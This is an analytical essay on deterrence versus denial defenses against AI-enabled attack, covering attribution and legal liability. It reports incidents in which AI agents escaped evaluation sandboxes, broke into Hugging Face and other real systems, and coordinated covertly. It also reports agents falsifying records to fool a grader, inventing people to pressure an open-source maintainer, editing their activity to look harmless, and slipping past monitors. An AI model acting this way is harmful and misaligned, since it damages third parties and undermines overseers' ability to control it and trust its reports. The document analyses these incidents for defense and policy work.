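# Deterrence-based and actor-agnostic defenses against AI-enabled attack

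## Three ways a defense can stop an attacker

Deterrence-based defenses protect a target by threatening attackers with consequences such as prison, a lawsuit or a counterattack. Actor-agnostic defenses make attacks fail or do less damage, regardless of who the attacker is or what they want. Most societies use both and have seldom needed to separate them, because nearly every attacker so far has been a person or group with something to lose. AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through software tools with little or no human direction, make the distinction matter in practice, because defenders need to know which defenses would still work against an attacker that ignored every threat.

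### Deterrence, denial and incapacitation

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished force from threats in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Force seizes, blocks, confines or disables, and its success depends on the opponent's strength. A threat depends on what the opponent wants to avoid. Schelling wrote that force "will work against weeds or floods as well as against armies", whereas suffering needs a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. For example, a bulldozer can push its way down a road regardless of what other drivers want. The driver of an ordinary car has to threaten a collision, which works only if the other driver values car and limbs, sees the danger and is in control of the vehicle, so the threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle".

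Schelling also noticed that the same tool can serve both purposes. Jail, for example, can restrain criminals or frighten them. It succeeds as restraint when it holds as many offenders as possible, but as a threat when very few have to be locked up.

Deterrence changes an attacker's choice by threatening a consequence the attacker wants to avoid. Denial makes an attack fail or do little damage, whether or not it discourages the attacker. Incapacitation removes an attacker's ability to act, for example by jailing a burglar or shutting down the computers an AI runs on.

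In a 1960 essay quoted in *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025), the political scientist Glenn Snyder divided deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by punishment rests on the threat and the capacity to hurt the attacker, while deterrence by denial rests on "having the capability to deny the other party any gains from the move", for instance with an army that can block an invasion. Denial mainly lowers the attacker's chance of gaining anything, and punishment mainly increases the harm the attacker can expect, though Snyder granted that the two overlap. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), he tried to bring together dissuading an attack and defending against one, which strategists had treated separately.

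Deterrence by denial is a form of deterrence because the would-be attacker holds back after concluding that the attack will fail. But the same defense can also stop an attacker who never considered it, and the word "denial" covers that effect too. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) likewise treats denial as a strategy in its own right and sorts it by when it takes effect. An adversary may lose its capabilities before it attacks, which is close to incapacitation. The attack may stall on its way. It may reach the target but achieve little because the target is strong. Or it may do real damage without benefiting the attacker, because the victim has spare capacity and recovers.

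The difference is clearest once deterrence has failed, because a defender who invested in denial still has a working defense. Schelling made the converse point that the power to kill a hundred million people in the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons was terrible as a threat but useless for stopping a Soviet attack.

Threats remain popular because they take few resources when they work. Schelling observed that societies deal with crime mostly by hurting offenders afterward, or threatening to, and much less by living behind electric wire, masonry walls and armed guards. Rushby reports that Bryan Clark and Dan Patt want the Pentagon to retire the concept of denial, partly because it puts disproportionate costs on US forces and may not be feasible against newer forms of aggression. Rushby's survey of the literature also cites Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman, who judge denial more reliable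 than punishment.

A threat can fail in more ways than a defense such as a patched server, because a threat depends on what the adversary thinks. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists Schelling's conditions for an effective threat, none of which a patched server has to meet. The defender must communicate the threat clearly, know what the adversary values, make the threat credible, and reassure the adversary that it will not be punished if it complies.

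### The attacker's calculation

Deterrence aims to change a person's choice to commit an offense. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. On this view, offenders need no special motives, because what sets them apart is that their benefits and costs differ from other people's.

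In the usual notation, someone who expects a gain Y from an offense, and who faces a penalty S with probability q, has an expected utility of

q × U(Y − S) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where U converts gains and losses into utility. If every unit of gain or loss counts the same, the expression reduces to Y − q × S. Attacks can also fail, and trying costs something, so the expected gain Y becomes p × B − c. The attacker then goes ahead when

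p × B − c − q × S > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the attacker's gain from success, c is the cost of trying, q is the chance that the defender catches the attacker, and S is the penalty. Zero is the value of doing something else. The formula assumes that an attacker who gets caught keeps the gain. This is often true for anyone whose aim is destruction, but often false for thieves.

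Suppose that p = 0.5, B = 100, c = 5, q = 0.3 and S = 200. The attack is worth 50 − 5 − 60 = −15, so a calculating attacker stays away, but the margin is small. With the other numbers fixed, the attack is worth less than zero only if the penalty S is above 150, or the chance of capture q is above 22.5 percent. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. In this simplified version the two matter equally, because the result depends only on their product.

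If S is 0 and everything else stays the same, the attack is worth 50 − 5 = 45, and the attacker goes ahead. Catching attackers more often doesn't change this, because q is multiplied by zero. The attack is still worth 45 even if the defender catches the attacker every time.

If S stays at 0 and a stronger defense cuts p to 0.02, the attack is worth 2 − 5 = −3. A calculating attacker gives up again, this time because of deterrence by denial, and would do so at any p below 0.05. An attacker who does not calculate, or whose aims no outsider can quantify, attacks anyway and fails 98% of the time. In the first case, the same attacker would have succeeded half the time, with or without the penalty.

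The same numbers illustrate two weaknesses of denial. First, if trying costs 1 instead of 5, the result rises to +1 and the attack is worthwhile again, so lowering the cost of an attempt undoes part of what a strong defense achieves. Second, with a 2 percent chance per attempt, an attacker who can make 35 independent attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are often far from independent, since a trick that fails against a repaired flaw will usually fail again, but the number of attempts matters a good deal when the attacker is software.

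Zilincik and Sweijs object that such calculations misdescribe how people decide. People tend to fear losses more than they desire gains, and emotions can override both tendencies. An adversary who faces the loss of its weapons may therefore take greater risks than the calculation suggests. The objection is fair, and the formula will not predict what anyone does, but it does show where each defense has its effect. The objection also applies mostly to deterrence, because the 98 failures in 100 do not depend on the attacker's psychology.

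### Sorting eight defenses by the term they change

The table applies the formula to eight defenses against AI-enabled attack.

| Defense | What it involves | Main term | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Establishing which machine, person or organisation is behind an attack | Raises q | Can reveal which hardware to shut down |
| Legal liability | Making developers, operators or accomplices pay for harm | Raises S | Gives those parties a reason to take precautions, which can lower p |
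| Identity checks | Verifying who a buyer is before supplying something open to misuse, often under the name know-your-customer (KYC) | Raises q | A refused sale raises c or prevents the attempt |
| Retaliation | Striking back at the attacker | Raises S | Incapacitates if it destroys what the attacker needs |
| Hardened software | Removing or containing the flaws that an intruder exploits | Lowers p | Raises c, since intruders must work harder |
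| Far-UVC light | Inactivating airborne microbes in occupied rooms with ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres | Lowers p | Lowers B by slowing any outbreak that does start |
| Metagenomic surveillance | Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, to notice pathogens nobody was looking for | Lowers B | May give investigators evidence, which raises q |
| Redundant infrastructure | Keeping backups that take over when a component fails | Lowers B | Lowers p if the attacker needs a complete outage |

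Attribution, liability and retaliation act mainly through q × S, which is zero when S is zero. Hardened software, far-UVC light, surveillance and redundancy mostly change p and B. Identity checks are harder to classify. Recording a buyer's name helps the police after an attack, so it deters only buyers who fear the police. If the seller refuses the sale, an attacker is denied the product whether or not they fear the police.

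Liability can also combine deterrence with denial, though less obviously. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) suggests placing it on the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, while doing catastrophic harm. This would threaten owners, who certainly can lose money, and lead them to secure their computers better, which is a form of denial.

B is the attacker's gain, whereas the defender is concerned with damage. Gain and damage rise together for an attacker who wants a blackout or an epidemic, but they diverge for an agent that breaks into a system for a purpose nobody has identified. A defender can calculate expected damage without using B, by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each one succeeds and the harm that a success does. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts only by influencing the attacker's choice, while incapacitation reduces it directly.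 Denial reduces the chance of success and the harm from each success.

The forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* points out that some defenses protect against disruption with no conscious perpetrator, as sprinklers do against accidental fires. This offers a rough test of whether a defense is actor-agnostic. Far-UVC light inactivates ordinary influenza viruses, wastewater sequencing can pick up natural outbreaks, and backup generators run after storms. Lawsuits and retaliation fail the test because they need a perpetrator. Hardened software is a less clear case, since many flaws do harm only when somebody exploits them, though a patch also stops a self-copying worm that has no aims.

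A defense that works without identifying the attacker may still depend on what the attacker cares about. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), names four means of preventing harm online: punishment, denial, norms, and entanglement, where an attack would also hurt the attacker's own interests. Nye argues that the difficulty of tracing attacks does not strongly hinder the last three. However, norms and entanglement still require an attacker who cares about a bad reputation or a self-inflicted loss. Of the four, only denial works on an attacker who cares about neither.

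### Three attackers

How much each defense achieves depends on which of three attackers it faces.

The first is a person who uses AI to do harm, which is called misuse. This attacker has a body, a bank account and a future, so every term in the formula applies. AI can still defeat deterrence without changing the penalty. If a capable model raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 in the worked example, the attack is worth 70 − 5 − 60 = 5, and someone the same law used to deter now goes ahead. Some human attackers were already hard to deter. Nye quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden, who worried less about China damaging infrastructure than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose".

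The second is an AI agent that exceeds its orders but has an identifiable developer or operator. For example, a company gives an agent a legitimate task, and the agent breaks into somebody else's system to complete it. A fine may mean nothing to the agent, but it matters a great deal to the company, which can restrict the agent's access, watch it more closely or switch it off. Threats therefore still have some effect, but indirectly, by changing what the company does before and after the agent acts. They have no effect during the break-in unless the company has built in a way to interrupt it.

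The third is a rogue AI, an agent that keeps running and acting outside the control of any person or organisation. An operator might lose control because the agent's aims were never the intended ones, somebody sabotaged it, or failures spread through a group of agents working together. A court may still hold a developer responsible for the original mistake, but the developer can no longer recall the agent. Incapacitation remains possible if somebody can find the computers it runs on and has the power to shut them down. Whether the agent itself could have anything to lose is an open question, so it is prudent for a defender to assume S = 0, which changed the result in the worked example from −15 to 45.

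This sorting matters in practice because a strategy called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, puts money and engineering effort first into defenses that lower p and B. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up technologies that favour defenders in the physical, biological, digital and information domains, without giving more power to central authorities. He wants protection that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The proposal resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier idea of differential technology development, although *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes that Bostrom put equal emphasis on delaying dangerous technologies. Buterin also supports legal liability, so the strategy still includes threats. Critics dispute whether such defenses can arrive before very capable AI does.

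## Tracing an attack to whoever is responsible

Nobody can punish an attacker they cannot identify, whether through a lawsuit or a counterattack. Every threat of punishment therefore depends on q, the attacker's chance of getting caught, which is limited by how well defenders can attribute attacks.

### From a machine to a person to a sponsor

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intrusion worked; on the operational level, what the whole operation looked like and what kind of attacker would run it; and on the strategic level, who is responsible and why. Certainty usually drops from the technical level to the strategic. Forensic evidence can often settle how an intruder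 got in, but conclusions about motive need hypotheses and judgement, because "exploit code rarely reveals motivation".

An investigation usually starts with an indicator of compromise, such as a suspicious network address, the digital fingerprint of a known malicious program, or a sequence of actions a particular group has used before. These traces can lead to a machine, but its owner may have nothing to do with the attack. Some attackers own their servers, some rent them, and some hijack them from people who never notice that they are victims too. Rented servers help investigators because the hosting company keeps registration records and logs.

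Tracing an attack from a machine to a person depends largely on the attacker's habits and mistakes. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five members of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) whose control servers were active during Shanghai office hours and idle at lunch, at night and on weekends. The same year Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, investigated an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to someone named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album included pictures of military hats and of an office building, which Hartley located at a PLA unit's headquarters in Shanghai.

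Rid and Buchanan stress that investigators often link an attack to an organisation by identifying a person involved. A fighter jet's type and flight path can identify its air force without anyone naming the pilot, but hackers don't wear uniforms that show whom they work for. Some specialists, including staff at the security companies FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

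Linking the person behind an attack to a sponsor is often the hardest step. A state can hide its part in an attack by delegating the work to non-state hackers, a problem that *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines. Intelligence agencies have an advantage because they can draw on sources outside the hacked network. Moonlight Maze was a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, and eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that somebody has identified the source of much of the significant activity.

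An attacker escapes punishment if any one step fails, so the chance of punishment, q, is the product of the chances that each step succeeds. Suppose investigators find the machine behind 90 percent of attacks and trace it to a person in half of those cases, and courts then punish 60 percent of the people identified. Then q is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. In the earlier worked example, the attack was worth 45 before any penalty, and the penalty was 200. With q at 0.27, the attack is worth 45 − 54 = −9, so a calculating attacker stays away. If better disguises reduce the share of found machines that investigators can trace to a person from 50 to 30 percent, q falls to about 0.16 and the attack is worth about +13. The attacker then goes ahead, even though investigators still find the machine behind 90 percent of attacks.

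### The 2025 espionage campaign

Investigators can identify the people behind an attack even when AI did most of the work. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, finding flaws and sorting stolen data. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made data up, so the hackers had to do extra checking.

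The humans did little of the work, but they made the decisions that matter for deterrence: they chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. They could have called off the campaign if they had feared indictment or sanctions enough. The three steps of attribution therefore still applied, leading from the accounts to a group of hackers and then, in Anthropic's judgement, to a government behind them.

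The case also gave investigators a new source of evidence, the hackers' requests to Claude. Because the model ran on Anthropic's service, the company could examine these requests, which the victims could not see, and ban the accounts that made them.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to find and exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities but meant to keep the agents off the internet. Starting on 8 July, agents got around that isolation. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the benchmark, and they found working Hugging Face credentials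 that users had left exposed online.

According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Using the exposed credentials and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, they ran their own commands on the company's machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of machines. The research model did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

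*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction starts earlier than OpenAI's dates for the compromise because it includes the agents' activity on an outside machine they used as a base. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but the agents replaced failed approaches quickly enough to find a way in. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity benchmarks.

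*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' side. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, and they did not check OpenAI's own investigation.

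The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Some agents handed out assignments and others passed them on. All the central coordinators that the reviewers identified had stopped running by the morning of 12 July, before Hugging Face announced the attack.

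Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but neither guess was right. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement but could not name a suspect. By then it had closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

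While stopping the attack, Hugging Face had also recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises a correction that Hugging Face issued on 30 July. According to the correction, an unknown third party had set up the machine to run a cybersecurity testing tool, and ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as that machine, or relied on the benchmark's name, would have blamed the wrong party.

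OpenAI had missed earlier chances to see what its agents were doing. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had disabled an internal service, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

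On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. The alert came from a separate break-in by agents that had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and nothing yet connected the two incidents.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

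The tracing was complete nine days after the compromise began and seven days after it ended. It relied on reused infrastructure and matching credentials, which are ordinary evidence of the kind Rid and Buchanan describe. It also relied on some luck, because the alert that prompted OpenAI to investigate concerned a different break-in. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own by following up the hostname, but probably later.

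Hugging Face's own staff had already stopped the attack by the time it was attributed. Attribution did lead to incapacitation, as OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July and halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Hugging Face could not have taken either step itself because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers.

### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that, in three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations while attempting practice exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

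Published counts of these incidents differ because Anthropic later found another one. The three July incidents took place over six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. A later assessment by Anthropic added an incident from January 2026, bringing the total to four incidents, seven runs and four models. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the added case as a break-in to one third party's system, which would suggest four organisations, but Anthropic's summary of that case refers to "third parties" and the company gives no total for organisations. That number also depends on what counts as a victim. In one July incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, but Anthropic counts only one of their owners among the three organisations.

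Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations from July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Attribution therefore began with the developer rather than the victims, as Anthropic identified its own model first and then informed them. The January case stayed hidden until August. Rid and Buchanan had warned that victims rarely pay for an investigation when they see no obvious damage, and a victim who hasn't noticed an intrusion has no reason to investigate. An attacker whose victim notices nothing faces a q close to zero, at least until somebody on the attacker's side checks the records.

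The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behavior in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's four incidents do not include this case.

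In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

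Hartley followed "cpyy" to a real person with a photo album and a workplace. That kind of tracing would have found nobody behind the agent's invented contributors. Agents can also work without breaks and write fluent English whatever country their operator is in, so their working hours and language may not reveal where the operator is. In each of the Anthropic and AISI cases, the organisation running the agent made the connection from its own transcripts or network monitoring.

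### A company, but nobody who chose to attack

In the OpenAI case, attribution identified a responsible company but no person who had decided to attack Hugging Face, because there was none. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack. A hostname and a set of credentials linked the machines directly to OpenAI in July 2026, whereas in Hartley's case a person linked the machine to the organisation.

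People at OpenAI contributed to the attack by training a model for persistence, running it with reduced safeguards and letting an evaluation continue after an early warning. A threat of punishment could have influenced those choices, and Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. But such a threat would affect how carefully a company tests its models, not an attacker's calculation, since no one at OpenAI weighed the gains from robbing Hugging Face against the risk of prison.

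Hugging Face and OpenAI at first believed that the agents aimed to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could trick it. Such a record, which investigators of human hackers almost never get, makes the strategic question of why an attack happened easier to study, perhaps for the first time.

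The record is not fully reliable, though. Anthropic initially said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After further experiments, the company decided that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from Claude's own statements. The models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the OpenAI case, about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained entries that the agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the grader. The falsification was small in scale and not aimed at investigators, but the same techniques could be used to mislead them.

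### Open-weight models and rogue AI

The July tracing depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company held the transcripts, ran the monitoring that raised the alert, and told Hugging Face what it had found. If someone had run the same attack with an open-weight model on their own hardware, as Hugging Face thought possible, no developer would have held those records. Investigators would have had to rely on older methods, such as asking hosting companies who had rented a server or opened a storage account.

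Identifying the model would not help them much either. Rid and Buchanan made a similar point about malicious code. It is hard to tell who used software that many groups share, but investigators could link the Duqu malware to the makers of Stuxnet, which sabotaged an industrial plant, because the two shared unusual code that was not widely available. OpenAI's research model was similarly rare, since only a few OpenAI staff used it. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, knowing its name identifies its developer but not the person who launched the attack. If there is such a person, the threat of punishment still applies to them, but with a lower q.

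With a rogue AI, there may be no responsible person to find, even in principle. Attribution would then mainly help defenders find the machines to shut down, though a machine's owner might be another victim whose computer the agent had taken over. Tracing the agent to its developer could also help, because the developer might know the model's weaknesses.

Shutting machines down also requires speed. Hugging Face reported that its attacker used many short-lived computing environments and moved its control channel between public services. The agents gained control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours, while attribution took nine days. If an agent could copy itself at a similar pace, even a correct attribution after nine days might identify only computers the agent had already left. Nobody has observed a rogue AI copying itself like this at scale, and the July agents depended on OpenAI's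 hardware throughout.

Blaming the wrong party for an attack could do more harm than identifying the right one late. Schneier predicts that the same attack would cause an international crisis if it came from a Chinese company's model. Between 16 and 20 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, and the 2025 campaign had already given people a reason to suspect a state. Rid and Buchanan warn that investigators' preconceptions can shape how they read ambiguous evidence. An agent that invents contributors to an open-source project could presumably also plant evidence against a government, although none of the agents in these incidents is known to have tried.

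### AI as an aid to investigators

AI may also make attribution easier. Hugging Face noticed its intruder with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. It then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. It also used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the attacker's encrypted commands.

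Cheaper analysis could matter most for small incidents. Rid and Buchanan described many intrusions and too few investigators, so that how hard a victim investigated depended largely on the damage. If an AI system can examine a minor breach for a few dollars, more victims will investigate. Developers can also use AI to search their own records on a scale no human team could manage. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

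Relying on AI for this work has problems. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. Anthropic's first search, which also used AI agents, missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. In later tests, some of its AI monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's own reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. AI also makes attackers harder to trace. Hugging Face pointed out that agents let attackers test more paths and increase the amount of evidence that defenders must interpret.

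The July incident suggests that AI helps more with working out how an attack happened than with identifying who was responsible. By 16 July Hugging Face had used AI to reconstruct much of the attack but could not name the model or its operator. Two companies later identified both by comparing their records. In the earlier example, finding the machine every time instead of 90 percent of the time would raise q only from 0.27 to 0.30. Doubling the chance of getting from the machine to a person would raise it to 0.54, but this step depends on whether a hosting company, model provider or seller kept a record of the customer's identity.

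## Legal liability for developers, operators and accomplices

Legal liability threatens the people and companies around an AI agent with penalties, and they can then restrain it. The penalty S may be zero for the agent but large for its developer, operator or accomplices. Investigators traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, which, unlike the agents that broke in, has money, managers and a business that a court can restrict. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes how a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before releasing a system.

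### Intent, negligence and strict liability

The strength of this threat depends on what a prosecutor or victim has to prove. Suppose a pet tiger mauls a neighbour. A keeper who opened the cage to set the tiger on the neighbour acted with criminal intent. A keeper who knew the lock was broken and did nothing was reckless. A keeper who never checked the lock was negligent, taking less care than a reasonable person would. Under strict liability, the keeper pays even if the cage was sound. Serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness, but a victim suing for compensation can often win by showing negligence.

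A developer that only wants to save money will compare the cost of a precaution with the damages it avoids. Under strict liability, its expected cost is

K + q × p × H

where K is what it spends on precautions, p is the chance of an incident, H is the harm, and q is the chance that a victim traces the harm to the developer and wins in court.

Suppose an incident would do $100 million of harm. Better isolation of test machines costs $3 million and cuts the chance of an incident from 5 to 1 percent. If victims always win, a developer that skips the isolation expects to pay $5 million in damages. Paying for it brings the expected total to $4 million, including $1 million in damages, so the developer pays for it. If victims win only half the time, skipping isolation costs an expected $2.5 million and paying for it costs $3.5 million, so the developer takes the risk. In this example, strict liability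 gives the developer a financial reason to pay for isolation only if victims win more than 75 percent of the time.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Isolation therefore costs it $3 million in total, and the rule works once q is above 60 percent. But this assumes the court knows which precautions were reasonable. A judge can ask whether a test machine had an internet connection, but will find it harder to decide whether the company should have run fewer tests or trained a less persistent model. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to consider those choices too, because it pays whether or not it took reasonable care.

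The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of care are still forming. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

### Hacking law and the missing intent

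The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It also lets victims sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) said in early August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. It suggests that prosecutors could use a provision on recklessly causing damage, because OpenAI ran a highly capable hacking model with safeguards off and a partial connection to the internet.

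Under this provision, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Cohen and colleagues compare the July intrusions with the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from its creator. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction in 1991, which shows that a person can be guilty of break-ins that a program carried out on its own. Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers and released it on purpose. He misjudged how much damage it would do, but the court held that the prosecution did not have to prove he intended the damage. OpenAI, however, built a test environment that was supposed to keep its agents in, so the comparison is weakest on intent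 to gain unauthorized access, which a prosecutor would most need to prove.

A prosecutor who lacks proof of knowledge could argue willful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that intent is hardest to prove when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could make it easier to prove. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, and it let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. But its staff did investigate that alert, which is some evidence against willful blindness.

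Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes him saying that a company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and go ahead anyway. That is stricter than disregard of a known risk, the test Cohen and colleagues have in mind. British prosecutors would face a similar obstacle. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the basic offense in the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to secure unauthorised access, so it may not cover negligent or reckless release.

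President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order helps with misuse, where the attacker's intent is the same whether the tool is an AI agent or a script, but it does not change what prosecutors must prove about an agent that acted without orders.

Criminal law that depends on what managers knew can also give them a reason not to find out. The doctrine of willful blindness partly counters this. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who gave approval whenever they reduce safety controls, because the record can help defend against a charge of recklessness. Writing the assessment might lead a company to fix a weak sandbox, or it might only strengthen the company's legal defense.

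### The employee who isn't one

The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom eNCA quotes, points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For now, the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer's liability for an employee's conduct depends on the employee having committed a tort, a civil wrong that involves breaching a legal duty. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort for which the company would be liable, and the victim has to show that the company itself was at fault. If legislators gave agents duties, companies could become liable for breaches, even if the agents gave no weight to the law.

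Without such a change, a victim would probably have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. eNCA reports that OpenAI's developers had not anticipated the escape. However, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been happening internally for a while and that models had broken out of sandboxes before. Such testimony could help a plaintiff prove foreseeability. Calo expects later defendants to have more trouble claiming they were surprised, because proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

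The Anthropic break-ins raise the more ordinary negligence question of whether the company should have caught the misconfiguration behind them. A case against Meta would also involve a contractor. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a security test, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the firm running the evaluation. The hacked company could sue both Meta and Irregular, which could then sue each other over who should pay.

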